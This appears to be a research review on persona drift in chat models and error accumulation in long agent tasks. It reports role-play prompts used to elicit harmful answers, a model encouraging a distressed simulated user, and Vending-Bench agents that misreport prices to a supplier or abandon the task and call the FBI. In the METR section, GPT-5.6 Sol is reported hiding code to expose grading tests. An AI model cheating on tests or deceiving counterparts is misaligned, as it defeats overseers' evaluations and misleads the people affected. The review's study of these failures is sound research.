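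A low position makes harmful answers more likely but not inevitable. The researchers gave models a role, then asked a harmful question on the next turn. Models farther from the assistant tended to give harmful answers more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Limiting movement along the axis

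Lu and colleagues also tested a way to hold the assistant in place, which they call activation capping. Let $h$ be the activations at one position in the text, $v$ the axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position allowed. The program replaces $h$ as follows:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

If τ is 5 and the model's position is 2, this adds three units of $v$ and brings the position up to 5. A position of 7 stays the same. The best τ was near the assistant's average position, so the cap must also alter many ordinary replies. The cap worked only when the researchers applied it in several neighbouring layers, 8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama.

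The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on 1,100 prompts that ask a model to adopt a harmful character and then make a harmful request. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time without the cap, so after a reduction of that size roughly 26 to 35 per cent would still succeed.

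The evidence that capping helps in long conversations consists of a few examples. In one, Llama without the cap encouraged a distressed simulated user who wanted to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap on, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The four performance tests also provide little evidence about whether capping harms fiction, where a model may have to write as a ghost or a villain for many pages.

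### The assistant as a fallback

Companies often give an assistant a name and personality. In February 2026, an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, replied to its user's greeting as if Paul were someone else. The agent had just handled a series of automated "heartbeat" checks. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) first suspected that these checks had gradually worn the character away.

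Experiments ruled this out. The agent did not fail in any of 46 tests in which the system prompt, the operator's instructions at the start of the model's input, described Paul on every turn. But the agent's software had included the description only on the first turn, while keeping the conversation itself on later turns. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat check failed, and further checks did not make failure more common.

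Conversation could keep an agent in character as Paul for a while without the description. None of 20 sessions lost the character when the agent had just had a friendly exchange with a person instead of a heartbeat check. Other agents seemed to recover after the user corrected them, but 17 of 18 then answered as Claude when asked who was speaking. With the description in place, all 17 answered as Paul.

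The trained assistant took over from the assigned character in this test, which is the clearest difference from a base model. When the context no longer supports a base model's narrator, anything likely in the training data can follow, such as reader comments or a recipe. The test covers one model and one assigned character, but the result fits the return of Qwen's information broker to its usual position. In both cases, the assistant was easy to displace and easy to bring back.

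### Models in conversation with themselves

A human user keeps bringing new material into a conversation. Without one, the model's only input is its own text, as in a base-model rollout. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model, describes a test of this. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom".

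In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most were discussing cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or descriptions of silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

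Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it did not intentionally train for it. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, where Claude had a specific task or role, so it doesn't occur only when Claude is free to choose the topic.

When the copies could end a conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. The content of the late turns may therefore come partly from forcing a finished conversation to continue. Ivgi and colleagues' list prompts similarly forced the model to continue when they required more items than it could recall.

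Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such endings in debates. Two copies of a model discussed one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. Claude Opus 4.5 had only 10 turns because of its cost. The researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic. They then compared how widely each model's final replies varied with how far they were from those of the nearest other model:

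| Model | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 |

Ko and Geiping read scores above 1 as evidence that each model ends in a region of its own. The formula doesn't support that reading, because it cannot produce a score below 1. Let $W_A$ be the average squared distance of model A's endings from their centre, $W_B$ the same for the nearest model, and $D$ the distance between the two centres. The score divides the average squared distance between A's endings and B's by $W_A$, which works out as

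$$S_A=1+\frac{W_B+D^2}{W_A}.$$

Two models with identical endings would score 2, and half of the models in the table score lower. The scores alone therefore neither establish nor rule out separate regions. The plotted paths are better evidence. The models' replies start close together and move apart over the conversation, and repeated runs of selected models reached similar regions. The pattern also persisted when both copies had a neutral role, so the instruction to argue doesn't explain it.

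When two different models debated, their final replies were 24 per cent closer together, on average, than when each talked to itself. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation and led its partners to do the same, while GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest towards its partners. A model's final replies therefore depend on its partner as well as its own training.

### Whether these endings are a return to base-model behaviour

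A long conversation between two copies of a model is unlike most post-training data. One theory is that the models therefore revert to the habits of their base versions and produce repetition and gibberish. Some endings do look like this. In an informal experiment in early 2026, two copies of GPT-5.2 began with a sensible discussion of climbing and ended by repeating the same short line about climbing grades to each other.

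The same experiment tested the theory on OLMo 3 models with 32 billion parameters, whose developers have released checkpoints from different stages of post-training. Copies of each checkpoint talked for 30 turns from five different openings:

| Stage of training | Typical conversations |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, step 1,000 | Lists of safety policies, with ever longer chains of postscripts |
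| Instruction tuning, step 6,000 | Whole paragraphs repeated word for word, in all five conversations |
| Training on preferred answers | Programming tutorials and fantasy stories whose plots advance |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Physics, gene editing and deep-sea animals |
| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Short, calm phrases about being present, in four of five conversations |

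Post-training seems to shape what these endings contain. The exact repetition became more complete between steps 1,000 and 6,000, and the copies repeated an assistant's stock offers of help. The calm phrases appeared late in reinforcement learning, when the model had moved furthest from its base version. If the endings were a return to the base model, they should have been most common at the start of post-training and then faded.

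The assistant character's repetitions may still depend on induction heads, which copy earlier text in base models and could copy a polite paragraph just as well. The comparison included only post-trained checkpoints, with five conversations at each, so it can't show what the base model would have done. The finished OLMo models' conversations also did not follow a single pattern. Some became endless farewells in changing words, and others kept to a subject.

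### Long coding sessions

The conversations described so far lasted at most 50 turns, but a coding agent may work through thousands of steps. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such work changes the assistant's manner. They took a real session from Anthropic's Claude Code, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, and saved the transcript as it stood at 12 points. They then asked 23 models from ten organisations unrelated questions, with one of these copies as context each time.

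One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed any preferences, as assistants usually do, got 3, and one that simply chose Python got 0. As a control, the models answered the same questions after filler text with the same length and turn structure as the session. The difference between the scores after the session and after the filler shows the effect of the session's content, separate from its length. In the main tests, the models received about 30,000 characters of context at a time, not the whole session.

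For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session. Among Anthropic's models, the difference ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.83 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning models were not consistently better or worse than others.

The main weakness of the comparison is that all of these models read a transcript that a Claude model had written. For a model from Google or Meta, the test measures how readily it adopts the manner of another system's text. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how all 23 models change over their own sessions.

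The effect was also much weaker in a larger test. Over 57 sessions from Claude Code and a similar OpenAI tool, Claude Sonnet 5 lost an average of 0.165 points according to the main judge. Other judges disagreed even about whether the score fell or rose. A further extension in September 2026 found large differences between new models, from almost no change for GPT-6 to 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5.

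"Drift" may be the wrong word for this change, because the models seem to have responded to being in the middle of a coding session rather than changed gradually over its course. In the 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first measurement and became slightly smaller later. Sessions with their contents shuffled, or from unrelated projects, had a similar effect. Compaction, in which the software replaces older text with a summary to save space, made almost no difference across 169 cases.

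Ding and colleagues then preceded each question with a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and showed it how to reply with a single command. Scores rose almost to the maximum for nearly every model. This is weak evidence that the assistant character had returned, because the reminder largely supplies the expected answer to a question about favourites. When they tested whether models followed new formatting rules, the exchange improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a similar exchange that didn't mention the assistant's identity worked equally well.

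The change of manner also had practical effects. After the real session, the four Anthropic models more often added explanations when a user had asked for only a command. Several other models kept to the format but wrote much longer answers than they did after filler text, at least ten times as long in the most extreme cases. Newer models often still passed the strict formatting tests.

### Explanations of persona drift

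In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B departed from an assigned persona within eight rounds of conversation with a copy of itself. They proposed that the system prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. This could explain why a model loses a character that exists only in the prompt, but it can't explain the drift that Lu and colleagues measured, because they gave the tested models no system prompt.

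Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tried to counter such fading with reminders. Four models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full description of the student at intervals reduced the rate of drift by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder by 22 to 27 per cent. Instructions that named the behaviours the model was showing too much or too little reduced it by 87 per cent.

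If fading attention were the whole problem, repeating the full description should have worked about as well as anything else. But the comparison isn't quite fair. Each reminder applied to a single reply, so the character could fade again between reminders. The specific instructions also came from a model with access to the ratings the researchers used to measure drift.

A second explanation is that feedback amplifies small biases. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), Scott Alexander compares Claude's self-conversations to a game in which ChatGPT repeatedly reproduces its own last image. A bias too small to notice in one picture can dominate after a hundred rounds. Alexander suggests that training for compassion and curiosity gave Claude a slight leaning towards spiritual talk, which grew in the same way.

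We can express the idea in a simple formula. Suppose that each reply carries over a share $r$ of the previous reply's spiritual tone and adds a small bias $b$. The tone then levels off at

$$\frac{b}{1-r}.$$

The final level is twice the bias when $r$ is 0.5 and fifty times the bias when $r$ is 0.98. $r$ stays low when a user changes what the model responds to, for example by asking about flatworm genetics, and stays high when two copies of the model echo each other. This fits the finding that a model's position depends strongly on the latest message, since in a self-conversation that message comes from the model itself.

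But feedback doesn't push everything to an extreme. When Ko and Geiping gave both copies a neutral role, the models settled at different levels of support for the topics instead of becoming steadily more extreme. The formula allows for this if $r$ is well below 1, but it doesn't explain why spiritual tone should carry over so much more completely than an opinion.

A third explanation is that post-training only partly defines the assistant, a fictional character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its other training. Ko and Geiping attribute this view to nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous author of *the void* (2025). It would explain why drift is greatest when users ask what the model experiences, since the model has no established character of this kind to follow. A coding request leaves fewer gaps because the model can infer from the task what a helpful assistant would write.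 But the explanation doesn't predict which pattern will fill a gap, so it is compatible with almost any departure from the assistant's usual manner.

The second and third explanations complement each other. An underspecified character leaves room for a small bias, and feedback can then make that bias dominant. Fading attention may add to the problem when a company assigns the assistant a custom character.

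In April 2026, nostalgebraist wrote in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that assistants seem to be getting less coherent as characters even as they become more capable. This is an impression from reading samples, not a measurement. Older assistants struck nostalgebraist as more uniform and generic, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seemed to vary their style more and change direction more suddenly. Instruction tuning often reduces the diversity of a model's writing, which could have made the older characters look more consistent. The coding-session results don't show a common trend, since Claude Opus 5 changed its manner more than the older Opus 4.1, while GPT-6 hardly changed at all.

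## Agents that read their own mistakes in long tasks

An agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many turns, using tools such as a search engine or an email account. The program adds each action and its result to the model's input, so a mistake stays in view until it leaves the context window. The same situation causes exposure bias, but with tokens instead of whole actions. The tests of long coding sessions measured whether an assistant keeps the same manner, while other tests measure whether it keeps doing the work correctly.

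### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which a model can fail only by carrying out its instructions badly, because it is given the plan and the knowledge it needs. The prompt provides the knowledge in a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. The user provides the plan by naming one word in each turn, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7.

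The researchers used two scores. Task accuracy is the share of runs in which every total so far is correct. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If a model writes 58 after "coach" and −6 after "doubt", the last turn is correct because the model added the right number, −64, but the run has already failed.

They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right every time. Larger models lasted longer, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50 per cent task accuracy within 15 turns. Turn accuracy also fell steadily during the runs, so a constant error rate adding up over many turns does not fully explain the failures.

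Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up a word or add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total. Most of the difficulty therefore came from looking up numbers and updating a total at the same time.

### Errors planted in the history

Turn accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because mistakes accumulate in it. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. When the history has no errors, any drop from the first turn is due to length. Histories with errors are the same length, so any further drop is due to the errors.

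Both effects appeared, but the first was largely absent in models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. These models were nearly perfect at turn 100 if all the earlier answers were correct. Their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

As with repeated sentences, an accurate predictor would show some of this effect too, because a ledger full of mistakes probably had a careless bookkeeper, who is likely to make more. The researchers similarly suggest that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors. If so, there is no reason to expect larger models to be immune. Self-conditioning therefore doesn't necessarily make the model a less accurate predictor, but it is a fault in an agent, because the user wants the correct total.

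Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason they give is that the program deletes the models' earlier reasoning, which may have helped them start each turn afresh and ignore the false totals. The models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

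Asking Gemma 3 models to write out their reasoning steps did not stop them from doing worse after a history with errors. But the history also contained their earlier steps, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two reasons is right. A reasoning model that resists planted errors can still get stuck in a loop within a single answer.

Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, no tested model managed more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

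To look for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in 48 per cent of cases in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 33 per cent in WebShop (shopping tasks) and 20 per cent in GAIA (questions for general assistants). They warn that such judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat a failed search simply because it can't generate an alternative.

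### From accuracy per step to task length

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. It completes H steps without a mistake with probability p<sup>H</sup>. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step (%) | Steps that half of all runs survive | Steps that 80% of runs survive |
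|---|---|---|
| 90 | 7 | 2 |
| 99 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When accuracy per step is high, the number of steps that half of all runs complete without an error is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. LeCun's argument against models that write one token at a time rests on the same formula, but Sinha and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from it. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the achievable task ten times as long, though the gain looks minor in a test of single steps. Task length can therefore keep doubling while the gains in accuracy shrink, as when accuracy rises from 99 to 99.5 per cent and then to 99.75.

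The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects an error. Self-conditioning breaks the assumption of independence, but it doesn't change the lengths in the table, because a run without mistakes contains none for the model to read. If accuracy stays at 99 per cent as long as every earlier step is correct, half of all runs reach step 69 without an error. Those runs would be shorter if accuracy fell as the text grew, even without mistakes.

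Self-conditioning affects how many errors follow the first. Suppose the error rate is 1 per cent until the first mistake and 5 per cent after it. Over 100 steps, 37 per cent of runs contain no mistakes, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1 per cent, but the average number of mistakes per run is about 2.5 instead of 1. The extra mistakes make no difference if a single one ruins the task, but they can cause failure if the agent has time to repair one error but not three.

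### The first vending-machine test

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents the longer and less tidy job of running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and tell a second agent to stock the machine. It saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold goods.

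| Agent | Average net worth ($) | Worst run ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,218 | 476 |
| o3-mini | 907 | 369 |
| Human, one run | 844 | 844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 594 | 439 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 373 | 264 |
| GPT-4o | 335 | 266 |

Each model had five runs. Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, but in its best runs it tracked sales by product and found that weekends were busier, which the human participant had missed.

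Many of the failures began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent told the second agent to stock the machine. The goods sometimes arrived later in the day, so the second agent reported errors. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents treated the missing goods as a crisis.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The program kept prompting it to continue its mission, and the agent replied that the business was dead, and later that the business was "physically non-existent" under the laws of the universe. In a dispute over goods that had in fact arrived, Haiku gave a supplier 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually shortened the notice to one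 second.

In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of calling the tools, and did so for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar breakdown after its replies turned into a story about a despairing agent. The agent in the story noticed the date on a delivery email, and Gemini then restocked the machine and made some sales.

These transcripts resemble base-model rollouts that change genre or build on a false statement, but Backlund and Petersson did not plant or remove errors, so we can't tell how much self-conditioning contributed. They checked whether agents failed because their memory had filled up. Across nine models, the average day on which sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the average day on which memory became full. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory,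 which would fit self-conditioning because mistakes stay in the input for longer, but a longer input could do the same harm by itself.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs, the company that developed the test, has replaced it with a harder one. As Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* explains, agents now run the business for a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers demand refunds. Agents have better tools for notes and reminders, and only the final bank balance counts. The new scores are therefore not comparable with those of 2025. These are averages of five or six runs from September 2026, including results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

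| Developer | Model | Final balance ($) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 15,515 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 11,182 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 10,537 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,235 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 5,422 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 35 |

The best agents now use their tools at a steady rate all year. In 2025, every model's daily tool use had dropped sharply after about 120 days. Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 around Astra's average, which is too small for any of the five runs to have ended near zero, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. In the first test, every model had some runs that failed.

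Many of the faults that Andon Labs now reports require coherence. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old one had charged prices that were each about 79% of what it had really paid. An agent that had lost track of its business could not have done this. Other models lose money through poor judgement. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on GPT-5.1, which trusted suppliers too much and paid one that had gone out of business.

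An agent can also score low because it knows too much about the test. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth. The agent recalled details from the benchmark's paper and treated bankruptcies and complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, points out that final results alone give little information about why an agent succeeds or fails.

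### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated this horizon at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR's tracker *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

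Sinha and colleagues modelled their measure on the time horizon, but their running total allows no errors, while an agent on a software task can fix a bug before it submits the program. If a 16-hour task took 1,000 steps and any error meant failure, a model would need an accuracy of 99.93 per cent per step to succeed half the time. A model that can repair its errors needs much lower accuracy. A long time horizon may therefore reflect rare mistakes, good repairs or both.

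It may also reflect cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted the expected answer from hidden source code. OpenAI had to approve METR's summary before publication. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

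Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work, because tasks that a program can grade tend to be neater than real ones. Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. In Naam's analysis, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. In a direct trial, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Neither finding shows that the agents lost coherence, since an agent can stay on task throughout and still do mediocre work.

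### Tools, tests and fresh contexts

In a base-model rollout, all the new text comes from the model, so if the narrator of a memoir gets a date wrong, the model receives no outside information that could correct it. An agent that checks its stock or runs a program receives information that doesn't depend on its earlier statements. Agents can also use tools for work that models do unreliably. For example, a few lines of code could keep the running total in Sinha and colleagues' task without errors.

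The model still has to interpret what a tool returns. The daily fee was evidence that Sonnet's vending business was still open, but the agent took it as evidence of theft.

Tests help because an agent can fix the errors they catch. Suppose that an agent makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps, that a test catches nine out of ten mistakes, and that the agent always fixes those. Only 0.1 per cent of steps then leave a lasting error, and half of all runs get through 693 steps without one, compared with 69 steps without the test. The test must be reliable, however, and asking the model to check itself works less well. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total at every turn, Gemma 3 improved at first but then ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Separate tests can also be unreliable.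 In METR's evaluation, an agent that can find the hidden tests can pass them without solving the problem.

A fresh context removes old mistakes from view. When Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, it kept a correct running total for longer the fewer turns it saw. This works because the model needs only the last total and the next word. An agent on a software project has to carry forward far more, usually as notes or a summary. If the summary contains an error, the agent starts again with that error and without the earlier text that might have exposed it.
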